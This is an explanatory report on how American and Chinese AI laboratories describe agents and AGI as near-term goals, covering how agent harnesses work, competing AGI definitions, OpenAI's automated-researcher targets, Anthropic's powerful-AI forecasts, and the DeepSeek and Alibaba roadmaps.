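# Agents and artificial general intelligence as near-term goals of American and Chinese AI laboratories

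## What agents, AGI and the leading laboratories are

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to the results. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Companies in the United States and China now sell agents, and many of them say agents are a step toward their goal of AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that within a decade human-level AGI went from far-fetched speculation to "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organizations.

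### From chatbot to agent

Both chatbots and agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Suppose an online shop's checkout adds the sales tax twice. A programmer using a chatbot finds the code that looks responsible, pastes it into the chat window, reads the suggested correction, copies it back into the file and runs the program. If the fix fails, the programmer pastes the error message into the chat. Course notes from the University of Maryland call the unit of work with a chatbot "a snippet", and a person has to copy each snippet between the chat and the file.

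With an agent, the programmer types a request to fix the failing tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should) and waits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to that company's programming agent, breaks such a job into six steps. For the shop they might go like this:

1. The agent runs the tests. One fails, on the checkout total.
2. It reads the error output: the test expected $108 and got $116.
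3. It searches the project for files that deal with sales tax.
4. It reads those files and finds that two of them add the tax.
5. It edits one file to remove the duplicate.
6. It runs the tests again, and if any still fail it goes back to reading.

The model inside an agent still only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and a working loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The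 loop ends when the model replies with a plain message. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the same distinction more abstractly, between a model by itself, which maps a prompt to a response and retains nothing, and an agent, which accumulates state as it works.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each call lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session can get lost. Only notes that the agent saved to a file carry over to the next session. These notes are a workaround for the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

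Companies use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for those that follow a path programmers fixed in advance, but acknowledges that some customers call both "agents". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it scores on tests. Sales material tends to blur the two. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised.

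Programming was an early success for agents because they can check their progress at each step by running tests. But the corrected checkout could pass its test and still break refunds if nobody wrote a test for refunds. For reasons like this, Anthropic still calls human review crucial.

### How laboratories make a model

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters, which set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

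Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. The reward can come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Using automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The shop's failing test could serve as such a check.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Running them takes a larger share of compute than it once did, because newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and an agent queries its model again after each round of tool calls.

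After training a model, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access, or publish them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters others can download, modify and deploy, even if the training data stays secret. The developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards relatively easily.

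### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

People interpret "roughly the full range of human mental work" differently. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lists four thresholds in use: AI that matches people at AI research, at the non-physical parts of science generally, at all cognitive work in the economy, or at all work including manual labor. A system that designs excellent AI models but cannot run a small business or load a dishwasher would be AGI to someone who cares about AI research, but not to someone who cares about the whole economy.

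One such dispute began in 2023, when Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. More test results would not have ended the argument because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts, the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Even people who agree on a definition struggle to turn it into a test. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because humans vary widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to include or how to combine the scores. This is a serious problem for a mathematical definition, but for practical purposes an examiner can stipulate the reference point, tasks and scoring, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They compare AI systems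 with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities drawn from an established psychological theory. GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with the storage of long-term memories a glaring weakness. But these percentages depend on the choice of abilities. Five months later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that no clear framework for measuring progress existed, and proposed their own. In an announcement of the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a contest to build the tests that framework still needed. Without an agreed test, one laboratory could announce AGI and a rival could deny it even if both reported their results accurately.

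Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring a system to be more capable than large organizations of people. There is even less agreement on what ASI means than on what AGI means, but Meta uses the term in the name of Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of its AI division.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later defined it as improvement in a system's capacity to improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) allows the loop to be a research organization of people, agents, automatic tests and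 data centers, not just one program rewriting its own code, so long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. Heavy use of AI alone doesn't meet this condition. Agents that halve the time a laboratory spends on bugs meet it only if the time saved leads to a model that speeds up the following round as well.

The speed of such a loop depends on how strongly each gain feeds back. If capability *x* grows in proportion to itself, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. If capability also raises the growth rate, as in d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², each doubling takes less time than the one before, and mathematically *x* becomes infinite at a finite date. Talk of a "singularity" comes from this second curve. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to flatten any real curve long before that, though they say nobody knows where the flattening would start.

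### The laboratories

Five American developers appear throughout this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the GPT models and Codex, and Microsoft has backed it since 2019. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models and Claude Code. Its investors include Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its AI work from its large advertising business and became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

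Ownership is more complicated among the Chinese laboratories. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen models in-house. By March 2024 it had also invested in five competing developers, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracker of Chinese AI from the German institute MERICS. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua University who spun the company out of research there in 2019. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), published soon after Zhipu went public, described the company as focused on state customers. Moonshot, led by Yang Zhilin, makes Kimi. MiniMax makes language models and a video generator, Hailuo.

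ByteDance and Tencent are internet giants that fund their AI work from much larger businesses. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the assistant Doubao, which leads the Chinese consumer market and has 168 million monthly users, according to MERICS. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as a principal AI researcher.

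DeepSeek, which fits neither pattern, grew out of a hedge fund and publishes its models' weights. Graylin and colleagues, reporting from Shanghai in the summer of 2026, describe it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. They attribute its valuation to its status as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it. They do not say how large the state's stake is.

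### From chatbots to agents, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Chinese search company Baidu announced a rival, ERNIE Bot, four months later. Over the next two years developers improved their models mainly by making pretraining runs larger. Then they began to train models to reason at length before answering. The first prominent example was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled o1, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell almost 17% in a day.

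Better reasoning helped models carry out long chains of tool calls, which require planning and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. Zhipu followed in July with GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent skills in one model, and by January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2 could sustain 200 to 300 steps of tool use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributors from 13 countries, reports that agent releases accelerated sharply during 2025 and into early 2026. Descriptions of what agents could do soon went out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do independently. During 2026, an engineer supervising AI agents moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language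 to another in under two weeks.

As of December 2026, the strongest public American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The strongest Chinese open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba keeps the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, private.

### What counts as evidence of a goal

Companies have an incentive to talk about AGI whether or not they are building it, because the term attracts investors and recruits. A remark on a podcast or at a conference commits a company to nothing. A dated target is better evidence because outsiders can see whether the company misses it. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the usefulness of that target depends on the company saying what would count as success. Filings by listed companies are more reliable still, because misleading investors carries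 legal penalties. Second-hand remarks are less reliable. ChinaTalk's record of Chinese laboratory leaders speaking at a January 2026 summit is an English translation, cut by half, of a transcript that a technology influencer account posted online. It is good evidence of the speakers' general positions, but poor evidence for any claim that depends on their exact wording.

Spending is harder to fake, but a data center can serve paying customers as easily as research. At that summit Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Qwen, said that meeting delivery commitments already used most of the team's compute, whereas OpenAI and others could put a huge amount into next-generation research. Lin had an obvious interest in making Qwen's resources sound scarce, but if the description is roughly right, the split between research and customers is more informative than the total. Hiring is similarly ambiguous,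 since Tencent would want a former OpenAI researcher to improve its WeChat assistant as much as to pursue AGI.

What a laboratory builds is the best evidence of whether it is pursuing AGI, but this evidence can be hard to interpret. A coding agent makes money whether or not AGI arrives, so it fits both an AGI program and an ordinary software business. Research with no immediate customer, such as work on continual learning or on systems that automate the laboratory's own experiments, would be stronger evidence of an AGI program, but outsiders see little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that public knowledge is especially limited about systems that companies use only internally.

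## What American laboratories say they are building, and by when

Of the five American laboratories, OpenAI has set the most specific dates, but they are for an automated AI researcher, not AGI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly give forecasts. Meta has published an aim without a date, and xAI's dates come from remarks by Elon Musk.

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AGI in this sense has to be an agent, because it must be "highly autonomous". "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of what employers spend on wages, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the work includes plumbing and nursing. OpenAI gives no date in the charter and says the timeline "remains uncertain".

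The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test to their contract, under which AGI also had to generate about $100 billion or more for early investors. Under that test, a system could outperform people at most jobs and still not count as AGI.

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, when asked when AGI would happen, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting years. He said OpenAI would build the automated researcher and define what that meant, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition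 for AGI". In a post the next day, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced, Altman called both targets internal goals, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and warned that "We may totally fail at this goal".

Altman's stated reason for avoiding an AGI date is fair, because a predicted date can't be checked if nobody can identify AGI. In a podcast interview that December, covered in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, Altman said of AGI that "we never defined that", although OpenAI had published a definition seven years earlier. He proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence, which he suggested defining as a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could,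 even a person with AI help.

OpenAI also has a strategic reason to aim at automating research. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, an automated researcher brings AGI closer under any definition, so OpenAI can pursue one without settling what AGI means. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called recursive self-improvement OpenAI's "new AGI".

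A research target is easier to check than an AGI date only if its wording stays put. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the original livestream, and OpenAI restated the target in June 2026 and again that September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The descriptions of what should exist by March 2028 differ:

- October 2025, on the livestream, as Engadget quotes it: "a legitimate AI researcher".
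- October 2025, in the post that Kellogg reproduced: "a true automated AI researcher".
- June 2026, from Altman and Pachocki: "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with OpenAI's own staff.
- September 2026, from OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, which the company aims to have work "under human supervision".

OpenAI has kept the same target date for a year, but its June goal is much less ambitious than the first two versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the October goal as a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. In the June version, the system would do a significant fraction of the work alongside human colleagues, and OpenAI says only that it "may" achieve this. OpenAI could be quietly retreating from its earlier goal, or its aims could have changed,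 since the same document describes automating everything as dangerous and says that people should keep setting the direction.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that completes "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The company doesn't seem to have weakened this definition just before the announcement. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had reported in March that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, was preferable to a human intern for most tasks.

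It is less clear how well the system does an intern's job. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Human interns need direction too, so the interventions don't disqualify the system. But these figures are for tasks that take hours, and the definition includes tasks that take days. OpenAI met its target if an intern only has to be able to do a few days' work sometimes, with guidance. The evidence does not show that it met a stricter standard, under which a researcher could hand over such a project and expect it back finished.

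The automated researcher is the first of three goals in *Built for broad benefit*. The others are to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Used this way, the term AGI refers to a product rather than a milestone. The Decoder describes personal AGI as an assistant for work and everyday life that people reach through ChatGPT, a web browser and future devices.

OpenAI needs such products to pay for its research. At the time of the livestream it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, and Altman said those plans would eventually require hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue a year. Codex brings in revenue, and OpenAI's researchers also use it to write code and run experiments. The Information had reported that automated research was one reason OpenAI focused so heavily on coding.

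### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers "AGI" too imprecise and writes of "powerful AI" instead. Amodei first defined it in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated the definition in January 2026. For Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which includes proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels.
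- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as browsing, ordering materials or directing an experiment, and does it better than the most capable people.
- It takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification when a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams.

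Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It sets a higher bar than OpenAI's in one respect, since a system could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs without matching a Nobel laureate at anything. It also depends on hardware, so a laboratory with a brilliant model but only enough chips to run a thousand copies would fall short.

Anthropic gave its best-known date for powerful AI in March 2025, when it sent the White House recommendations for an AI action plan. On its website, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but in the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Readers can check the website's forecast against events, but no later event could disprove the submission's claim because it gives only the earliest plausible date.

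Later statements put the date further out. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if AI's scaling laws (the observed link between more computing power and better performance) held for "only a year or two longer". Counted from June, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The near end of that range is more than half a year later than the website's, and the far end is more than a year later.

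As of December 2026, the window given on the website has begun, and it runs into early 2027. AI systems already meet part of the definition. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at major AI companies. Agents can also complete some projects that last days. But AI doesn't yet do every kind of computer work better than the most capable people, which the definition also requires. Anthropic's statements from 2026 still place powerful AI in the future. Its paper on competition with China says the country of geniuses "may be close at hand". The 2025 forecast looks too early, perhaps by a year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes progress since the summer as drastically fast and argues for slowing it.

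Agents are central to Anthropic's account of how it will reach powerful AI. Its March 2025 recommendations cited Claude Code as evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon. Claude Code is a commercial product, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was also writing much of Anthropic's own code and so speeding up work on the next models. He thought one generation of AI might autonomously build the next within one or two years, the same period he gave for powerful AI. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes the September essay as treating recursive self-improvement as already under way across the industry, including at Anthropic. If so, Anthropic can use the same product to earn revenue and to work toward powerful AI, at least while customers and researchers want the same things from a coding agent.

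### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's leaders use the term AGI freely but apply different standards for it. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the most creative people. He has suggested testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did by 1915. A model that could only rearrange existing theories would fail, however much physics it knew.

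Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a less demanding term, "Minimal AGI", for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. It wouldn't need to be able to invent general relativity, because most people can't. Legg reserves "full AGI" for systems that can also match the achievements of exceptional people, which is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. Legg has long preferred grades to a single threshold. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper he co-wrote sets out five levels of AGI, according to a comparison of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The lowest level, "Emerging", corresponds to an unskilled person.

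Legg expects Minimal AGI sooner than Hassabis expects AGI because Legg's definition requires less. If Google had a model in 2028 that could do ordinary office work, learn an unfamiliar card game and follow the plot of a film, but had never produced an original theory, then under their current definitions Legg could call it a Minimal AGI while Hassabis denied that it was AGI. Both dates are personal forecasts, not promises by Google.

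Google can fund this work from its existing businesses, so it depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on revenue from agents. It still builds agents for customers, including assistants powered by Gemini, and it also uses agents in its own work. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has improved algorithms that Google uses in its data centers and in training Gemini.

Meta's aim is "personal superintelligence". In a July 2025 letter of that name, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and should help each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the aim of companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work. He called the rest of the decade decisive but gave no delivery date or test of success. He wrote more about who should use the technology than about what it must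 be able to do, an emphasis that suits a company whose business is consumer apps and, increasingly, smart glasses. An agent that knows its user well would be valuable to Meta even if it fell far short of superintelligence.

Musk has sometimes treated xAI's next model as a candidate for AGI, which he has defined as a system that can do anything a person with a computer can do. In October 2025 he gave the coming Grok 5 model a small but rising chance of reaching AGI, and expected to release it in early 2026. In November 2026 he was still promising the model, and predicted that it would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His most ambitious plan for agents is Macrohard, a project to reproduce the work of a whole software company with AI. If it worked, it would be a business and would also go a long way toward meeting his definition of AGI.

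### Are the targets marketing?

The goal of building AGI has helped OpenAI raise money since at least 2019, and its founders said so openly. That year, Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure for the company in *The OpenAI Mission* and explained that it would help "to raise more capital as we attempt to build safe AGI". The timing of the 2025 targets fits the same pattern. OpenAI needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which gives it a strong reason to offer investors a date. It announced the targets on the day it presented a corporate restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft, and Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, pointed out that the restructuring opened new ways to raise capital.

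Anthropic's date also supported its policy requests. It appeared in a document asking the government to tighten controls on chip exports and help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. Promotion may have influenced the wording of the public summary, which was firmer than the submission, but careless editing would explain the difference just as well.

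Recruitment is a weaker explanation, at least for the intern target. Telling researchers that their first job has been automated is unlikely to attract them, even if they want to join the laboratory they think is closest to AGI. Brown's remark about preferring GPT-5.6 came from a conference where young PhDs were lining up at OpenAI's booth to meet recruiters, and the reporter took the remark to mean that human internships at the company would be scarce.

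Advertising also tends to avoid claims that can fail in public, but OpenAI named a month for its goal, warned that it might miss it, and announced success that month, using a definition published in March. It then released figures that a marketing department would probably have left out. In September it disclosed how often people had to step in, and in November, as Udinmwen reported, it disclosed that its agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI's researchers also used the agents heavily, with the median researcher consuming more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August, up from modest amounts in January.

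OpenAI has sometimes underestimated how fast AI would progress. Nine days after the livestream, it wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics well before the end of 2026. A company that only wanted to excite investors would not have made such a cautious forecast.

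None of this answers the complaint in Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. Some of the evidence also measures activity more than achievement. OpenAI reported that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that this figure counts how long agents run, not what they discover. A failed experiment that runs all night raises it as much as a successful one.

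The targets are probably both sincere and useful for raising money. OpenAI's delivery of the intern is decent evidence that it organizes its work around them, but much weaker evidence that it will have an automated researcher in March 2028. It could also miss that date for reasons unrelated to capability. The company has said it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July 2026.

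The larger risk is that OpenAI meets its target date by choosing an easy version of the goal. Its agents already run for three times as many hours as people work, so it could argue today that AI does "a significant fraction" of its research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a harder goal, a system that sets its own research questions and runs the experiments with less human input. By that standard, the most relevant figure in OpenAI's September report is the share of agents' output that went to high-level planning, which the company called minimal.

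## What Chinese laboratories say they are building

DeepSeek and Alibaba state the most ambitious goals of the Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek is pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the final aim. Both companies treat agents as the current stage and expect self-improving AI to come later, but neither gives a date for reaching its goal. Zhipu and Moonshot also talk about AGI, while Tencent talks more about its users than about AGI.

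### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's clearest public statement of its goal is a job advertisement. On June 25, 2026, the company announced that it would "at least double the size of every department" and told applicants that "Humanity is on the eve of AGI". *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (Liu, 2026) reports that the 33 open positions included jobs on a team called Agent Harness, which builds agents centered on code. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had said that the team measures its work against Anthropic's Claude Code. Recruiters exaggerate, and DeepSeek is also doubling its product and corporate departments, so it isn't hiring only for AGI research. But the Agent Harness jobs are decent evidence that agents are a priority.

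As DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, Bloomberg reported that Liang Wenfeng, the lab's founder, was telling prospective investors that AGI was a primary goal. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* relays the report. Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models and put research ahead of short-term revenue. DeepSeek did not comment on the record.

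In July 2026 a far more detailed account leaked, a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting Liang held with investors in May. It spread through WeChat groups as a PDF, and DeepSeek has not authenticated it. The business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warning that software had transcribed the recording, AI had tidied the result, and the text did not distinguish between speakers. Huxiu's editors had not checked it against the audio and cautioned that names, numbers and wording could be wrong.

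There is still some reason to believe the transcript. Two reporters at the newspaper National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026), wrote in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for it. Feng (2026), in *Low profile, high AI ambition*, reported that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed it. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai that cited the transcript, so it isn't further confirmation. Bloomberg's report came before the leak, so it supports the general claim that Liang puts AGI ahead of revenue, but the detailed roadmap depends on the leak.

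In the leaked remarks, Liang compares the route to AGI to climbing a staircase. elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks whose compilers warn that some wording may differ from the original, gives the steps in this order:

1. Chain of thought, in 2025. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Agents, in 2026.
3. Continual learning. Liang said that a model without it wouldn't deserve to be called the next generation.
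4. AI that improves AI. Liang described a "gradual singularity", at which a model can do everything people can do, including developing more advanced AI.
5. Embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots or other machines. Liang put it last but thought it might be where intelligence ends up, because what an ordinary person needs is labor, not a computer.

Liang argued for continual learning by comparing agents with employees. An accounts clerk who hears once that a certain supplier always splits its invoices will remember it next month. An agent must be given that fact again for each new job, along with every other fact that matters, and Liang considered it almost impossible to supply them all. He concluded that AI cannot yet replace employees, and said that nobody in the world had found a good method for continual learning. The argument is weaker for programming, where an agent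 can find much of what it needs in the project's files, than for jobs that depend on things people know but never write down.

Liang's self-improving AI resembles OpenAI's automated researcher, but he expects to need continual learning first. OpenAI is trying to automate research with agents that largely lack it. If Liang is right about the order, OpenAI must solve continual learning or find a good enough workaround by March 2028. The steps may overlap, though. Liang wanted DeepSeek's next model to help with the company's own development, and he said its models should be useful to DeepSeek first and to everyone else second, because that was the fastest way to AGI.

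The roadmap also determines what DeepSeek leaves out. Liang called coding agents the most important work at present and gave specialized agents for finance or medicine a lower priority. He had no interest in 3D or video generation, and he dismissed world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, as having little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He considered hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, a product problem that DeepSeek would work on but not focus on. He saw consumer apps and sales to businesses as by-products of AGI research. In November 2026 DeepSeek unveiled a new architecture meant to make agents more autonomous, according to China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026). This is consistent with the roadmap, but equally consistent with DeepSeek only wanting a better agent to sell.

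One report conflicts with the leak. After visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was moving toward multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text, because it considered this a prerequisite for AGI. In the leaked remarks, Liang called multimodality "a component", important for consumer products but separate from the main line of research. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek thinks AGI needs multimodality but doesn't expect it to be the hard part. DeepSeek could also have changed its mind in the two months between the meeting and the visit. Neither source is strong enough to settle the matter, because the leaked transcript is unauthenticated and Graylin and colleagues don't identify who described DeepSeek's view.

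Liang told the investors that restraint was a strategy for reaching AGI. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months, although Liang believed it could charge more. It also gives away the same models it runs for customers. He reasoned that cheap, open models make employees proud of their work, which helps keep the team together. He said a stable team was the one thing he could not give up, and that as long as he had it, he was certain to achieve AGI.

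Liang was trying to raise money, and companies often promise investors an enormous, distant payoff. But he also told them that a full turn to commercial business was very far off, which would have discouraged anyone hoping for quick returns. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek's way of organizing work is better evidence that he meant what he said. Liang said that assigned projects should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and that employees could spend the rest on whatever research they thought important. A company that cared mainly about selling agents would probably not work that way.

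### Alibaba

The evidence for Alibaba's goal is much better, because its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced it on stage on September 24, 2025, at Apsara, the company's annual cloud computing conference in Hangzhou. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu defines AGI as "an intelligent system with human-like general cognitive abilities", says its arrival seems inevitable, and says its purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. He expects AI to then advance to superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself.

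ChinaTalk (2025) described Wu's speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, and as a departure from the cautious, practical way such companies usually discussed AI. Wu was speaking for Alibaba, but Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) also treats the speech as a sign of what the Chinese state wants.

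Wu divided the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI learned from people's written knowledge. In the second, AI assists people as an agent, using tools and carrying out tasks. Wu said this stage had already begun. In the third, AI improves itself and surpasses people.

Wu thought the third stage would require raw data from the physical world. A car company plans next year's model using customer surveys and internal meetings, and an AI that sees only the survey results is relying on other people's summaries. Wu argued that an AI with direct access to all the raw data from the vehicles could design a far better car than a human team. The third stage would also require self-learning, in which models build their own training systems, improve their own architecture and learn from each interaction. Wu's self-learning combines two of Liang's steps, continual learning and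 AI that improves AI.

Wu considered programming important for much the same reason Liang did. He said that agents still handled mostly short, standardized tasks and would need to write code to take on long, complicated ones. An agent that can program can build tools its developers didn't give it. Ding Yu, a vice president at Alibaba, made this point in July 2026 in *AI agents will transform digital productivity into a new form of production* (Ding, 2026), and added that code is a practical place to start because it provides high-quality data and fairly clear feedback.

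Six weeks after the September speech, at a conference in Wuzhen, Alibaba's Wu again described three stages, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported that he now called the middle one AGI. If he meant the same stage as in September, he was using "AGI" for a period of agents that had already begun.

By the September 2026 conference, Wu's theme had become intelligence as a commodity. *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, contrasted this with the previous year. Wu estimated that machines did less than 3% as much thinking as people and predicted that they would eventually do a thousand times as much. He also expected them to handle 99.9% of cognitive work eventually, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). The 99.9% figure follows from the thousandfold prediction, since 1,000 parts out of 1,001 is 99.9%. Both figures measure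 the volume of machine thinking, which is what a cloud company charges for, rather than its quality, so machines could reach them without being superintelligent.

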